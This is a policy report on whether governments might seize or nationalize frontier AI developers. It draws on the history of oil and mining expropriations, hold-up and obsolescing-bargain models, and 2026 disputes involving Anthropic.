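# Would States Expropriate a Frontier AI Developer? What the History of Nationalization Suggests

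## What could a state take from an AI developer, and in what ways?

Governments have often taken over private companies that held something valuable or dangerous, especially oil and mining companies. In early 2026, the US Department of War and the AI company Anthropic argued publicly over the military use of Anthropic's models. The dispute led more people outside specialist circles to ask whether a government could also take over a frontier AI developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability.

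A government might decide that a company's AI model is too important to stay in private hands, perhaps because the model finds security holes in software faster than any human team. The government could then seek the model itself, a say in who uses it, the company's profits, or everything. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats nationalization less as a question of ownership than of custody and authority, meaning who holds the model, who may use it and who decides on its release.

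### The words for taking

A state expropriates private property when it takes it by its own authority, with or without payment. Expropriation without payment is called confiscation. Nationalization puts a company or an industry into state ownership, through either expropriation or purchase.

UNCTAD's *Expropriation* (2012), a study by the United Nations' trade and development body, usually uses "nationalization" for takings across an industry or a whole economy, and "expropriation" for the taking of a single firm or plot of land. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, makes much the same distinction. By these definitions, a government that took over only OpenAI would be expropriating it but not nationalizing it. People who write about AI rarely use the terms this way, and the distinction matters little when only a handful of companies are at the frontier.

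A state can also expropriate property while leaving legal title with the owners. UNCTAD calls such a taking indirect if the owners lose control of the property, or all or nearly all of its value. Creeping expropriation does this gradually, through taxes, licences or orders that are each bearable but together strip owners of value or control. It is hard to distinguish from ordinary regulation, which also costs companies money but for which governments normally owe no compensation.

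International law allows outright expropriation if it serves a public purpose, does not discriminate, follows due process and is compensated. A state need not compensate companies for a regulation that genuinely serves the public, treats companies alike, follows due process and is proportionate. A government that restrains a dangerous model has a very strong public purpose, but its legal case is weaker if it restrains one company and not a rival with a similar model.

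Ownership also includes two separate rights, one to a company's profits and one to decide what the company does. In a company with one class of shares, each share carries both. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, gives the example of such a company with 100 million shares at $2 each. A government could take every share for $200 million, or take 51 per cent for $102 million and still hire and fire the board.

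Many technology companies have separated control from the claim on profits so that founders can raise money without giving up control. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 per cent of Meta and casts 61 per cent of the votes. A nonprofit holds 26 per cent of OpenAI and appoints its whole board. Anthropic has gone furthest. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, describes two classes of stock that have no claim on profits. Class T stock, which belongs to a trust of financially disinterested trustees, elects a majority of the directors. A single Class F share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own, carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters.

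A state that took only those two holdings would therefore run Anthropic, while the investors kept all their economic rights. Porcaro concedes that a court might be sceptical of such a novel seizure. A government could also do the reverse and take a share of the profits without any say in running the company, through a special tax or through non-voting stock like the stock that Alphabet, Google's parent company, already issues.

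### What the company consists of

A developer's board commands some things that the company owns, some that it rents, and some people who can resign.

| Part of the company | Who owns it | Could a state take it by order? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, mainly as trade secrets | Yes, and a copy is enough |
| Code, data and written methods | Mostly the developer, also as trade secrets | Yes, but not the unwritten know-how |
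| Staff | Nobody | No |
| Compute | Often cloud companies and chip lessors | Yes, but from those companies |
| Customer contracts | The developer, as one party to them | Yes, though many customers can leave |
| Cash | The developer | Yes |
| Debts | Lenders and suppliers hold the claims | They come along if the state takes the shares |

The obvious target is a developer's weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model. Because weights are files, officials could copy them and leave the developer with its own set. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains how US law protects weights as trade secrets. Copyright requires a human author, whereas weights come out of a mathematical process, and patents cover only some AI inventions. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme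 Court held that trade secrets count as private property under the Constitution's Takings Clause. This protection lasts only as long as the secrecy, so a government that published a developer's weights would destroy the property.

A seized model also becomes outdated quickly. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard draws on a few years of technical work at a frontier developer to imagine a seizure in which the government gets its copy of a model and competitors overtake it within a quarter. In this scenario, officials then switch to a newer model, which refuses some military requests because the developer trained the refusals into the weights. To remove them, the government needs people who know how to retrain the model.

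Code and training methods have the same legal protection and a similar weakness. A state can order a company to hand over its datasets, training routines and test software within days. But researchers have never written down much of the most valuable knowledge. Methods that suit one developer's model design may also not suit another's, so a state gains less by passing them to a friendlier company than by passing on a warehouse of chips.

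A state cannot take a developer's staff by order, because nobody owns them. A new board can replace the chief executive, but it cannot make a researcher stay or work eighty-hour weeks. California, where several leading developers have their offices, does not let employers use non-compete agreements to keep staff. Governments can still put indirect pressure on researchers, since many hold visas and some projects require security clearances. jhallard expects the staff's bargaining power to shrink as developers automate more of their own research, though nobody knows how fast.

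Compute, the chips and data centres that train and run the models, often belongs to someone else. Anthropic rents most of what it uses, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft own the machines. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Sebastian Herrera and Kahn 2026) reports at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases in the company's October prospectus, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. A government that seized Anthropic would acquire rental agreements, and would have to keep paying the rent or also seize data centres from some of the largest companies in the world. Google DeepMind's parent, by contrast, owns its data centres, but they also run Google's search engine, email and cloud business, so a government that wanted only the AI developer would have to separate it from the rest.

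Customers can leave even more easily than staff. About 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 ($13.1 billion of $16.3 billion) came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many contracts let them cut back or stop with little or no notice. In June the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver, roughly four months of sales at the first-half rate. A government could take over the contracts quickly, but a German bank or a Japanese carmaker might not keep sending its documents to a US government agency.

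Cash is the simplest thing to seize. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) puts Anthropic's at about $131 billion. Anthropic also has debts, including $42 billion of notes from the chip company Broadcom. The notes cover chip rent, and their 9 per cent interest is added to the debt instead of being due in cash, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo 2026). A state that took the shares would own a company that still owed these debts. If it took only the weights and the cash, the company would have few assets left to pay its creditors and landlords. Some of these are also shareholders. Amazon, for example, both invests in Anthropic and rents it computers, so a seizure could harm Amazon in both roles.

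### From reporting duties to a ban

Governments have many ways to control a developer short of seizing it. The lightest is a duty to report. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists four such duties: notifying the government before a very large training run, describing the company's security, reporting large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and sharing safety test results. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI imposed much of this on the developers of powerful models.

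At the next level of state control, officials test a model themselves before the public can use it. A June 2026 executive order set up a process for this in the United States that is voluntary for developers and gives the government 30 days of access before release.

A state can interfere with a company's business through priority orders, which require the company to serve the state ahead of its other customers. The US government used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, and in February 2026 it threatened to use the act against Anthropic.

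A government that can veto a model's release decides whether the developer has a product to sell. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

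The measures above leave the company's ownership unchanged, whereas an equity stake makes the state a part-owner. The Trump administration has already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and OpenAI has discussed giving the US government 5 per cent of itself, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Reuters in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). A 5 per cent stake would give the government income and perhaps some influence, but not control.

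In a forced sale, the state makes the owner sell to a buyer the state accepts, without having to own anything itself. A 2024 US law required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose the American market.

Most people picture full ownership when they hear "nationalization". Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes this for both companies. They would become government agencies, with their research publicly managed, like the national laboratories, and their computing run as a utility, like water or electricity.

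The heaviest step is a ban on private development, which also applies to companies that the state has not taken. Congress did this in 1946, when it made the government the sole owner of material that could fuel a nuclear bomb. For AI, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes two futures in which private developers would lose their freedom to build. In a "US National Project", the government races to build advanced AI itself and to control its development worldwide. In a "Halt", which Barnett and Scher favour, nobody builds frontier systems until the field can show that it is safe to go on. Only the National Project gives a government reason to want what a developer has, because under a Halt the weights would be locked away.

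The Cairo Review expects Washington to take these steps roughly in order, seizing a company outright only if milder measures fail or a crisis strikes. Washington followed this sequence less closely in June 2026, when the executive order on testing rejected any licensing of frontier models and the Commerce Department then stopped two of them by letter. Many writers call the middle of the range soft nationalization, meaning state control over a company's main decisions without state ownership.

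The line between regulation and expropriation also blurs here. Losing two products for eighteen days falls far short of expropriation under UNCTAD's test. A permanent veto over everything a developer trains would leave the owners with title to a business they could not run, though the government would still call the veto safety regulation.

### Home states and host states

A company's home state is the one where it is based, and a host state is a foreign one where it has assets. The classic oil seizures took place in host states. When Mexico expropriated its oil industry in 1938, the main owners were British and American, and the companies asked their home governments for help. Much of the international law on expropriation grew out of such disputes, and the investment treaties that followed let foreign investors bring claims directly against a host government.

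The leading AI developers are in a different position, since the government best placed to seize them is their own. OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet are American, and Washington can reach their headquarters, directors and most of their senior staff. If it tried to seize one of them, the company could not turn to its home government for protection and would have to rely on American courts. Chinese developers are in the same position with Beijing. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has less need of formal seizure because it can already steer companies through licences, state purchasing and the allocation of compute. The closest parallel to the oil nationalizations is Google DeepMind, which has an American owner but is headquartered in London and has a good part of its staff in Britain.

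Other host states have much less to take: some offices, local contracts, perhaps a data centre. They have more reason to worry about what the home state may do. When Anthropic withdrew its models in June, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Customers who use a model over the internet never receive its weights, so their governments had no copy to use instead.

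## Why is it hard for a government to promise it will not seize a company?

A company can sue another company that breaks a contract. A contract with a government gives weaker protection, because the government can change the law that the courts apply. This is as true of a company's home state as of a foreign host state. A minister may sincerely promise to leave a company alone, but the promise does not bind the next government, and the same minister may regret it once the company is worth ten times as much. *Expropriation Risk and Technology* (Opp, 2008) opens with a remark by Bernard Mommer, Venezuela's deputy oil minister: "The Government can promise you whatever it wants - it is not binding." Economists call this inability to make a binding promise a commitment problem.

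In some countries, constitutions and independent courts reduce the problem, mostly by making the government pay for what it takes, but they rarely stop it from seizing companies.

### Who moves last

*Political Risk as a Hold-Up Problem* (Shotts 2015) models the problem as a game with two moves. A company decides whether to build a factory, and the government then decides whether to tax the factory or seize it. If the government leaves the factory alone, it collects taxes on the profits. If it seizes the factory, it earns whatever it can by running the place itself and gains some political benefit, such as jobs for its supporters or the approval of voters, but it also suffers some political harm, perhaps a quarrel with the company's home state. The government seizes the factory when doing so is worth more than taxing it. The company can predict this choice before it spends anything. If it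 expects a seizure, it builds only if the profits it expects to make beforehand will cover the cost of the factory, which they seldom do.

Low taxes are dangerous for the company in this game, because a government that collects little from a factory also gives up little by seizing it. The power to seize can also hurt the government. If the government could give up that power, the company would build the factory and pay taxes. Because it cannot, the company may not build, and the government would then collect no tax. Shotts's example is Bolivia, which has immense lithium reserves under the Salar de Uyuni salt flat. After President Evo Morales nationalized the gas industry in 2006 and insisted that the state would keep sovereignty over the lithium, foreign companies were reluctant to invest much in it.

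An outside enforcer might help, and the United States once tried to be one. In 1962 Brazil nationalized a telephone company and was slow to agree on compensation. Congress responded with the Hickenlooper Amendment, which required the president to cut off aid to any government that seized American property and did not meet its obligations within six months. According to Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, Washington used the amendment only once, in 1963, when it cut aid to Sri Lanka over the seizure of American companies' petrol distribution. With no more aid to lose, Sri Lanka then nationalized nearly all the other petrol distribution in the country.

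### The obsolescing bargain

Investments run for decades, and Raymond Vernon, who studied multinational companies at Harvard, argued in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) that a company's bargaining position weakens during that time.

Suppose a mining company is considering a country that may have copper. Before anyone has dug, the company has more bargaining power, because it has the money and the engineers, can go to another country, and bears the risk of finding nothing. The government therefore offers good terms, perhaps a low royalty for thirty years. Then the company finds copper and spends heavily on shafts, a railway and a smelter, none of which it can move. Its threat to leave is now much weaker, since leaving means abandoning them. The risk that justified the good terms has also gone, and to a new government those terms look like a giveaway. Local staff meanwhile learn to run the mine.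 The government asks for higher taxes, then for shares, and sometimes it takes the whole mine. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain, because the original deal goes out of date once the investment has succeeded.

Rich democracies also reopen such deals. Thomas and Worrall note that Britain changed its basic tax rate on North Sea oil several times, from 45 per cent in 1978 to 75 per cent in 1982.

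Companies know this and try to remain necessary. Some spread a production process over several countries or delay a crucial investment. In Canada, Imperial Oil cancelled its Cold Lake tar sands project in 1981, after oil prices fell and the government introduced a new national energy programme. When the company resumed, it planned to build in six stages. "We want to make sure the incentives are still there," one executive explained. According to Opp, carmakers produce outdated models in countries where they fear losing their technology.

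Vernon's idea fits mines and oil fields better than factories, and studies of manufacturing and of investment in rich countries have given it much weaker support. Thomas and Worrall cite work by Bennett and Sharpe (1979) on the Mexican car industry, where power may even have shifted towards the foreign companies because local businesses came to depend on them and lobbied for them. A car factory needs new models from its parent company every few years, while an old copper mine needs much less from the company that opened it.

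### A bargain that enforces itself

If governments cannot make binding promises, it is puzzling that they do not seize every company. *Expropriation risk and technology* (Opp, 2012) explains this by the company's technology edge, meaning how much better the company runs the business than the state could on its own. The paper describes this edge as a source of property rights because it can protect an owner where the law does not.

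In the model, a company invests I every year and produces output worth Y, which leaves a profit P = Y − I. The state can take all of Y at any time. If it does, the company never invests there again, and the state runs the business alone and earns only a fraction q of P each year. A low q means the company has a large technology edge. The state values next year's money at a fraction d of this year's. The company pays the state t every year to deter seizure.

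The numbers in this example are this report's own. Let I be 100 and Y be 160, so that the profit is 60, and let d be 0.8 and q be 0.25. A state that seizes the company gets 160 now and 15 in every later year. Those later payments are worth 60 today (15 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2), so seizure is worth 220. A yearly payment t that starts now is worth t ÷ 0.2, which equals 220 when t is 44. At that payment, the state gains nothing by seizing and the company still keeps 16 a year, so neither side needs a court to enforce the deal.

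In general, the state keeps its promise if t is at least (1 − d)Y + dqP, and the company stays if t is at most P.

Now suppose the state is better at running the business, with a q of 0.75. After a seizure it would earn 45 a year instead of 15. Seizure is then worth 340, and the state needs 68 a year to leave the company alone, which is more than the company's whole profit of 60. The company cannot pay that much, so it does not make an investment of this size.

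A smaller project is sometimes viable when the full one is not. At a q of 0.65, the state would need about 63 a year from the full project, which is still too much. If the company invests only 55 and produces 110, its profit is 55. The state has less to seize, so about 53 a year is enough to satisfy it. The risk of seizure can therefore reduce investment even if no seizure ever happens.

An impatient state is dangerous even if it lacks the skill to run the company. If d falls to 0.6, a state that could earn nothing by itself would still need 64 a year not to seize the company, because it could take 160 today and values that more than anything the company can promise for later. The investment therefore fails at any q. Opp writes that a government might be this impatient because it expects to lose office, or because it is short of money and has profitable uses for it. Opp also cites a 2006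 analysis by Li, who found that seizures in developing countries were more common where governments changed often.

In the model, a more competent state can also end up poorer. When q is 0.5, the company stays and pays the state 56 a year, but when q is 0.75, the company stays away and the state earns 45 by running the business alone.

### Paying late

The state in this example receives 44 every year. Thomas and Worrall (1994) showed in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* that a company can often do better by delaying its payments to the state. Suppose it pays nothing in the first year and 55 in every later year. This is also worth 220 to the state, and a company that discounts the future at the same rate is no worse off. But from the second year, the promised payments are worth 275 to the state, and 220 is enough to deter seizure. The company could then produce up to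 215 a year without making seizure worthwhile.

In Thomas and Worrall's model, investment starts too low and rises over time, while the company's expected returns fall. Both sides can expect from the start that the state's share will grow, although in Vernon's account that growth looks like a broken deal. Thomas and Worrall think the same logic applies to factories. It may also explain tax holidays, which economists have criticised for favouring short-lived projects. Hungary gave Audi a tax holiday until 2011 for its plant in Győr, and Poland gave the General Motors subsidiary Opel one for ten years.

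Thomas and Worrall assume that the state is as patient as the company. Opp assumes a less patient state, which may want its money at the beginning. Whether it gets the money then depends on which side has more bargaining power when the deal begins. When Volkswagen bought into the Czech carmaker Skoda in 1991 for $1.4 billion, many carmakers wanted Skoda, and more of the money came early.

These bargains depend on the threat that a company will stay away after a seizure, but companies come back. Hajzler, in *Resource-based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies*, describes repeated cycles of seizure and return in Bolivia and Venezuela (FDI is foreign direct investment). Venezuela nationalized its oil in 1976, let foreign companies back in during the 1990s, often with royalties of just 1 per cent of revenue, and later seized projects again. Hajzler argues that both sides may have understood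 the risk, since a government with a bad record has to offer cheap mineral rights to make up for it. Still, if companies return after twenty years, a seizure costs the state less than Opp's model implies, and an owner has to pay more to prevent one.

The threat would be stronger if companies left together. Suppose two projects are the same size as the one above, but q is 0.25 in one and 0.7 in the other. If they have separate owners, the second fails, because the state needs about 66 a year and the profit is 60. If one owner has both and would withdraw from both, the state needs about 110 from a combined profit of 120, and both are safe. Opp offers this as a reason why conglomerates are common in poorer countries. Separate companies would struggle to make the same threat, because if the state seized only one, the other would have a good reason to stay.

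### Seizure for money and seizure for control

In Opp's model, the state takes the company without paying compensation. Opp notes that the model can also include sanctions against the state, or a benefit that officials get from control itself. The compensation payment and the figures in the rest of this example are this report's additions.

Suppose the state must pay compensation C of 100 when it seizes the company. In the case that failed, where q is 0.75, the value of seizure falls from 340 to 240, and the yearly payment the state needs falls from 68 to 48. The company can afford that and keep 12, so its ownership is safe again, even though the state could run the business fairly well. This works only if an independent court can make the state pay, because otherwise the government can break its promise of compensation too.

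Now suppose that the state also values control of the company at 20 a year, starting the year after the seizure, perhaps because it wants to decide whom the company sells to. Seizure is then worth 320 after compensation, and the state needs 64 a year to leave the company alone. That is more than the profit, so the state seizes the company and pays compensation.

| Case | Value of seizure to the state | Yearly payment it needs | Company keeps, out of 60 |
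|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.8, q = 0.25 | 220 | 44 | 16 |
| d = 0.8, q = 0.75 | 340 | 68 | Investment fails |
| The same, with compensation of 100 | 240 | 48 | 12 |
| The same, and control worth 20 a year | 320 | 64 | Seizure pays |
| d = 0.6, q = 0 | 160 | 64 | Investment fails |

Raising compensation to 120 would be just enough to prevent this seizure. But for every extra 1 a year that control is worth to the state, the compensation needed rises by 4, so a state that valued control at 50 a year would seize the company unless it had to pay at least 240. Courts normally base compensation on the property's market value, which need not reflect how much a government values control.

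A state that wants money will leave a company alone if it receives enough in taxes or if seizure would cost it enough. A state that wants control may have to be given some. If licences, contracts and inspections already gave the state three quarters of what it wanted, seizure would add only 5 a year, and 52 would be enough to prevent it. The owners would keep their company but have less say in running it.

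Control seems to have been a common motive. In *Foreign enterprise and forced divestment in LDCs*, Kobrin (1980) studied how less developed countries forced foreign companies to give up their local businesses. Governments wanted local subsidiaries to follow national policy instead of the parent company's global strategy, and they had many tools for this. Kobrin concluded that forced divestment was "a means rather than an end", except in a small minority of countries where ideology drove mass seizures. A government that took over an AI developer to decide who may use its models would have a similar aim.

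### Which industries states seize first

Opp's model also predicts the order in which a government seizes industries, starting with low-technology ones. Suppose a waterworks, a mine and a drug factory all have the same costs and output as in the example, and the state's q is 0.55 for the waterworks, 0.4 for the mine and 0.2 for the drug factory. With a d of 0.8, all three are safe. If a less patient government takes office and d falls to 0.75, it seizes the waterworks. At 0.7 it also takes the mine, and at 0.65 the drug factory. When a more patient government returns, the last industry seized is the first that private owners can run again.

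The historical record fits this loosely. Kobrin's data on developing countries, as Opp reports them, show a significantly higher risk of seizure in extraction and utilities than in manufacturing. Opp uses the share of revenue that listed American companies spent on research in 2005 as a rough measure of technology, and it was 1.1 per cent in extraction, 0.1 per cent in utilities and 3.3 per cent in manufacturing.

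According to Hajzler, mining and petroleum accounted for about 32 per cent of seizures in the 1970s and manufacturing for 27 per cent. Manufacturing had about two-thirds of all foreign investment in less developed countries in 1978, and extraction had one-eighth, according to Thomas and Worrall. As a rough estimate, seizures were therefore about six times as common in extraction as in manufacturing, relative to the money invested. In Hajzler's figures, all the companies a country seized in one industry in one year count as a single act, so 233 tea estates in Sri Lanka do not outweigh one giant copper company in Chile. Hajzler reports that counts of companies and estimates of value give similar results.

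This only weakly supports technology as the cause, because mines and power stations also have large sunk costs and governments consider them strategic. As of 2008, Opp knew of no formal test that separated these explanations.

High prices also make seizure more tempting. Suppose a boom raises the output in the first example from 160 to 200 for a single year. The state now gains 260 by seizing, so to prevent a seizure the company must pay it 84 that year instead of 44, which hands over the entire windfall. A fixed royalty would give the state only part of that windfall. *Price or politics* (Duncan 2006) found that seizures of mineral investments in developing countries were associated with price booms, as they were in Australia and Canada. Seizures were not linked to political or economic crises, except around independence.

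The largest waves of seizure did not follow any order based on technology. Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, counted 28 governments that carried out over 62 per cent of all seizures in developing countries between 1960 and 1985. They took foreign companies in every major part of the economy, from banks to factories. Most of these governments had come to power by force or at independence, in countries where foreigners owned the key industries. Kennedy explains the seizures as a political reaction against dependence on outsiders, and estimates of the state's ability to run a bank would not have predicted them.

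Kobrin's explanation of why seizures became rare after the 1970s also appears to conflict with Opp's model. In Kennedy's summary, Kobrin thought that developing countries no longer needed to own foreign companies because they had gained enough administrative and technical skill to control them through regulation. In Opp's model, a more skilful state is more tempted to seize. The two views can both be right if running a mine and supervising one are different skills. Opp's q measures only skill at running a mine, while better supervision raises what a state gets without seizing anything. Kennedy accepts that skills grew but thinks they mattered mainly because they made countries feel less dependent on foreigners, and expected seizures to return if countries felt dependent again.

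### The effect on research

An owner who fears seizure may also cut back on invention. *How Does Expropriation Risk Affect Innovation?* (Benavente, Bravo-Ortega and colleagues, 2024) starts from a standard model of economic growth in which people choose between research and other work. In the model, the risk of seizure lowers an inventor's expected profit and the value of a patent, so fewer people go into research. The paper then tests this on data from many countries over nearly two decades, using a statistical method meant to separate the effect of the risk from other differences between countries. Countries with higher risk spent less on research, had fewer skilled people in it, and produced fewer patents and scientific publications. The paper defines expropriation risk broadly enough to include corruption, so its results can't be used to estimate how much research one company would drop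 after one threat from a minister.

If the effect also holds for single companies, it makes the problem Opp describes worse. In Opp's model, a company's technology edge protects it from seizure, and the company keeps that edge through research. A company that cuts research because it fears seizure becomes easier to replace, and the state then has more reason to seize it.

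## When did governments seize oil companies and mines?

Seizures of foreign companies came in a wave, and a small group of governments carried out most of them. Kennedy used Kobrin's list to count 598 acts of expropriation in 79 developing countries between 1960 and 1985, treating all seizures in the same country, industry and year as one act. Of the more than 300 governments that held office in those countries, 28 carried out 374 of the acts, about 13 each, while the rest averaged fewer than one.

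These governments seized few companies, but the ones they seized were large. Kobrin found that fewer than 5 per cent of foreign-owned companies in developing countries lost their property between 1960 and 1976. Duncan cites an estimate that developing countries seized assets worth about $10 billion between 1956 and 1972, equal to nearly a quarter of the stock of foreign investment at the end of 1972.

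### The wave of the 1970s

*The Geoeconomics of Contract Enforcement* (Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez, 2026) dates the start of the wave of nationalizations to 1967, after which seizures across all industries rose from about 15 a year to about 40. Between 1967 and 1974, Chile, Peru, Zaire and Zambia nationalized foreign-owned copper mines wholly or in part. Five bauxite exporters, including Jamaica and Guinea, did the same with foreign-owned bauxite mines in 1974 and 1975. Mines with any state shareholding produced 2.5 per cent of the world's copper exports in 1960 and 43 per cent in 1970, according to figures that Duncan quotes.

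Duncan attributes the expropriations to jumps in prices. Mining contracts of the time mostly paid the state through export taxes, which rose far less than profits did when prices jumped. Duncan tested this explanation on seven minerals in 27 developing countries from 1960 to 2002 and found 50 expropriations: 20 seizures, 12 forced increases in the state's shareholding and 18 tax rises that broke the contract. Boom years, when the price was at least one and a half times its long-run average, made up 7 per cent of the observations but 34 per cent of the expropriations. The chance that a country expropriated a given mineral was 10.1 per cent in a boom year, compared with 1.5 per cent in other years.

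Price booms had much less effect after 1980. For a country halfway between full autocracy and full democracy, Duncan's estimates put the chance of expropriation in a boom year at 22 per cent in the 1960s and 1970s, and at 0.6 per cent later. Something besides prices must also have made governments readier to seize companies in those two decades.

Kennedy traces two political routes to mass seizure. Nineteen of the 28 governments took power through a coup, a revolution or a violent struggle for independence. Such governments regard their predecessors, and the contracts those predecessors signed, as illegitimate. In Peru, the army took power in 1968 when news broke of an alleged secret protocol between the old government and the International Petroleum Company. Seven more governments, led by committed nationalists and supported by the army, came to power peacefully through elections or popular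 independence movements. The remaining two, in Morocco and in Trinidad and Tobago, seized companies to win over supporters of their radical critics.

Foreign ownership of a vital industry also mattered on the peaceful route to mass expropriation. Salvador Allende in Chile, Juan Perón in Argentina, João Goulart in Brazil and Víctor Paz in Bolivia all had socialist aims. Only Allende became a mass expropriator, and only Chile still had an industry as vital as copper under foreign control. Kennedy's case studies explain who carried out mass expropriation better than they explain when. It is also easier to call a leader a dedicated nationalist after he has nationalized something.

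Paltseva and colleagues point to the end of military protection. Until the late 1960s the United States, Britain and France sometimes used or threatened force to defend their companies abroad. Their military interventions then fell from about 2.4 a year to 1, as the Vietnam War turned American voters against them and Britain announced its withdrawal from the Persian Gulf. When Arab oil producers cut off supplies to the United States in 1973, it did not respond with force.

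Paltseva and colleagues use records of 7,450 oil and gas fields that started production between 1960 and 1999. They compare American, British and French companies with companies from other rich countries, before and after the first group lost its military protection, in host states with strong and with weak checks on the executive. After the loss, American, British and French companies in states with weak checks began to delay production by two to four years, as the other companies there already did. Thomas and Worrall's model predicts such delays where only the host state's self-interest protects a company. The host governments' share of the profits also rose by about 20 percentage points. This is good evidence that the companies had relied on their home states' armed forces, but it does not prove that losing this protection caused the seizures. Other changes may have contributed, as many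 colonies had recently become independent, and in 1974 the UN General Assembly recognised states' permanent sovereignty over their natural resources.

### Why the wave ended

Seizures fell steeply in the early 1980s. Kobrin offered four reasons, which Kennedy summarizes and partly disputes. First, by 1976 developing countries had already nationalized almost all of their most sensitive industries, such as oil and mining, so little was left to take. Second, memories of colonial rule were fading. Third, officials had become skilled enough to regulate foreign companies without owning them. Fourth, after the oil shocks these countries needed foreign loans and investment, which a seizure would have put at risk.

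Kennedy accepts the first two but disputes the idea that skilled governments chose regulation because they calculated it was cheaper. He cites Iran, which had perhaps tighter regulatory control over foreign companies than any other developing country. Its revolutionaries still seized companies across the economy in 1979 and 1980 because they wanted the Shah's Western allies out.

He mainly disputes the argument that debt restrains governments from seizing companies. Countries that needed foreign money more were also more dependent on foreigners, a condition Kennedy blames for the mass seizures. Debt might therefore restrain a government for some years and then help bring a radical one to power. He warned in 1992 that Argentina was running a serious risk by selling its state oil company, YPF, and in 2012 Argentina took YPF back from the Spanish company Repsol. But oil was expensive in 2012,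 so high prices could explain the seizure equally well.

Falling prices explain much of the quiet period. In the developing countries he studied, Duncan found only one expropriation after 1979, in the Dominican Republic's nickel industry in 1987–88, when the price of nickel had almost tripled. Oil seizures returned with high prices in the 2000s, often in less open forms. Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin describe some of them on the economics website VoxEU. In December 2006 Shell had to sell 50 per cent plus one share of the Sakhalin-2 field to Russia's state gas company, Gazprom, after an environmental agency threatened to withdraw its licence. In 2007 Kazakhstan suspended the Italian company Eni's work on the Kashagan field, citing environmental violations.

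### What the statistics show about oil

Oil seizures suit statistical study because every producer faces the same world price and seizures are widely reported. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin extended Kobrin's list and counted 73 seizures of foreign-owned oil producers between 1960 and 2002. Seizures were more likely when the oil price was high relative to its long-run trend and when a country scored low on constraints on its chief executive. This held when they compared each country only with itself at other times, so permanent features such as geology or colonial history cannot explain the pattern. *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) reaches the same conclusion with data up to 2006.

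The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. Mahdavi (2014), in *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*, restates the estimates as odds ratios, where 1 means no effect. The ratios are 1.038 for the price and 0.994 for each extra point of constraint on the executive. Taken literally, these effects are tiny. Moving from the least to the most constrained government, a difference of six points, would lower the odds of a seizure by less than 4 per cent. But in Mahdavi's similar analysis of the same list of seizures, an oil price about 2.7 times its expected level multiplied the odds by between five and six.

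Mahdavi's study covers about sixty oil-producing countries from 1945 to 2005 (he gives the number variously as 61, 62 and 65). He dates a nationalization to the year a state founded a majority-owned national oil company. He estimates that, in an ordinary year, a country without such a company had about a 1 per cent chance of founding one.

| Change | Yearly chance of nationalization |
|---|---|
| Oil price rises from average to three standard deviations above it | From about 1 to 4 per cent |
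| Country joins OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel | From 1 to just under 5 per cent |
| Country goes from full autocracy to full democracy | From 3 to less than 1 per cent |

When oil prices rose sharply in 1974, the estimated chance of nationalization increased from 35 to 62 per cent in Qatar and from about 9 to 34 per cent in Gabon.

Nationalizations also spread from country to country. In the late 1930s a Brazilian commission held up two state oil companies as examples to follow: Argentina's and Bolivia's newer one, which had taken over Standard Oil's assets. Brazil soon created its own state oil agency. In Mahdavi's data, countries were more likely to nationalize in the year after others had done so, and the effect faded within about four years. He thinks the first country to act shows the rest that they will probably escape punishment. When he counted nationalizations in the same region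 separately from those elsewhere, the ones in the same region accounted for the whole effect. The estimated effect of price also fell by about two-thirds, which suggests that some of what looks like a response to prices is neighbours acting together. But neighbours have much else in common, so this does not prove that they copied each other.

Mahdavi's fourth factor, the feeling that a company is keeping more than its fair share, is the hardest to measure. He uses OPEC membership as a stand-in, since the cartel's founders wanted fairer prices. But countries that already meant to take over their oil may have been more likely to join, so the jump from 1 to 5 per cent is weak evidence that perceived unfairness leads to nationalization.

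The two studies also count different things. Mahdavi counts the founding of a national oil company, which does not always involve a seizure. Uganda's, counted as a nationalization in 2012, had almost no role in production. Guriev and colleagues count actual seizures, but only of foreign-owned companies. Neither study had good data on how left-wing a government was or how long its leader expected to stay in office.

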